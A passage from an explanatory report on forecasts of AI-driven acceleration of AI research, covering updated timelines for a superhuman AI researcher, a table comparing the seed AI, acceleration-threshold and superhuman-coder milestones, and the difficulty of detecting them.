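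METR's assessment led Lifland and colleagues to bring their forecasts forward. The most aggressive version of their August model had given a less than 4 per cent chance that AI would speed up progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026. A year earlier, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) had reported that the median chance given to a threefold acceleration by 2029 was 20 per cent among experts and 8 per cent among skilled general forecasters. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI's contribution is now five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Yet Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) had found that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, a figure later revised to 75 per cent. These findings are compatible, because AI can help researchers more than the scenario expected while benchmark scores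 and other measures lag behind it.

The group now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. It now defines this milestone as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI. The date depends a good deal on the method. When Lifland and colleagues adjust their model to match METR's estimate, its median is February 2027, while extending the trend in staff reports gives mid-2028.

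Ege Erdil, who helped to estimate *r* for chess software, is less convinced. He puts the chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 per cent (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*), while Kokotajlo puts it above 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

### The milestones compared

| | Seed AI | Anthropic's acceleration threshold | Superhuman coder |
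|---|---|---|---|
| What improves | The AI's own code and architecture | The company's models, from one generation to the next | The coding behind AI research, and through it the methods for training new models |
| Who improves it | Programmers at first, then mainly the AI | Researchers and AI together | AI writes the code, and people choose the experiments |
| Inputs needed | In the popular picture, only the AI and its existing computer; in the early texts, also years of programming and powerful hardware | Staff, data, and compute for experiments and training | The same, including 5 per cent of the company's compute to run the coders |
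| How to recognise its arrival | No agreed test | Progress is twice as fast, or the company expects it to be, with AI as a plausible cause | The AI meets the conditions for tasks, compute, copies and speed |
| What should follow | Runaway self-improvement and superintelligence | Possibly further acceleration | Algorithmic progress about 5 times as fast, then AI that takes over the rest of research |

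The superhuman coder has the most precise definition of the three, but it would still be hard to check whether an AI meets it. A company would have to compare its AI with its best engineers on every kind of coding its research requires, including projects that take months. The Automated Coder avoids these measurements, but it depends on a company's choice between its engineers and its AI, which no company has to make while it can keep both. Forecasters will therefore probably rely on indirect evidence such as staff surveys and benchmark trends, whose weaknesses METR has documented.

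Outsiders would also learn of these milestones late. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated in 2025 that companies' internal models were about 1.2 months ahead of their public ones, with a range from about a week to six months. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's median forecast, the superhuman AI researcher arrives only four months after the superhuman coder. If internal models were six months ahead, a company could have the AI researcher before the public had seen the coder.
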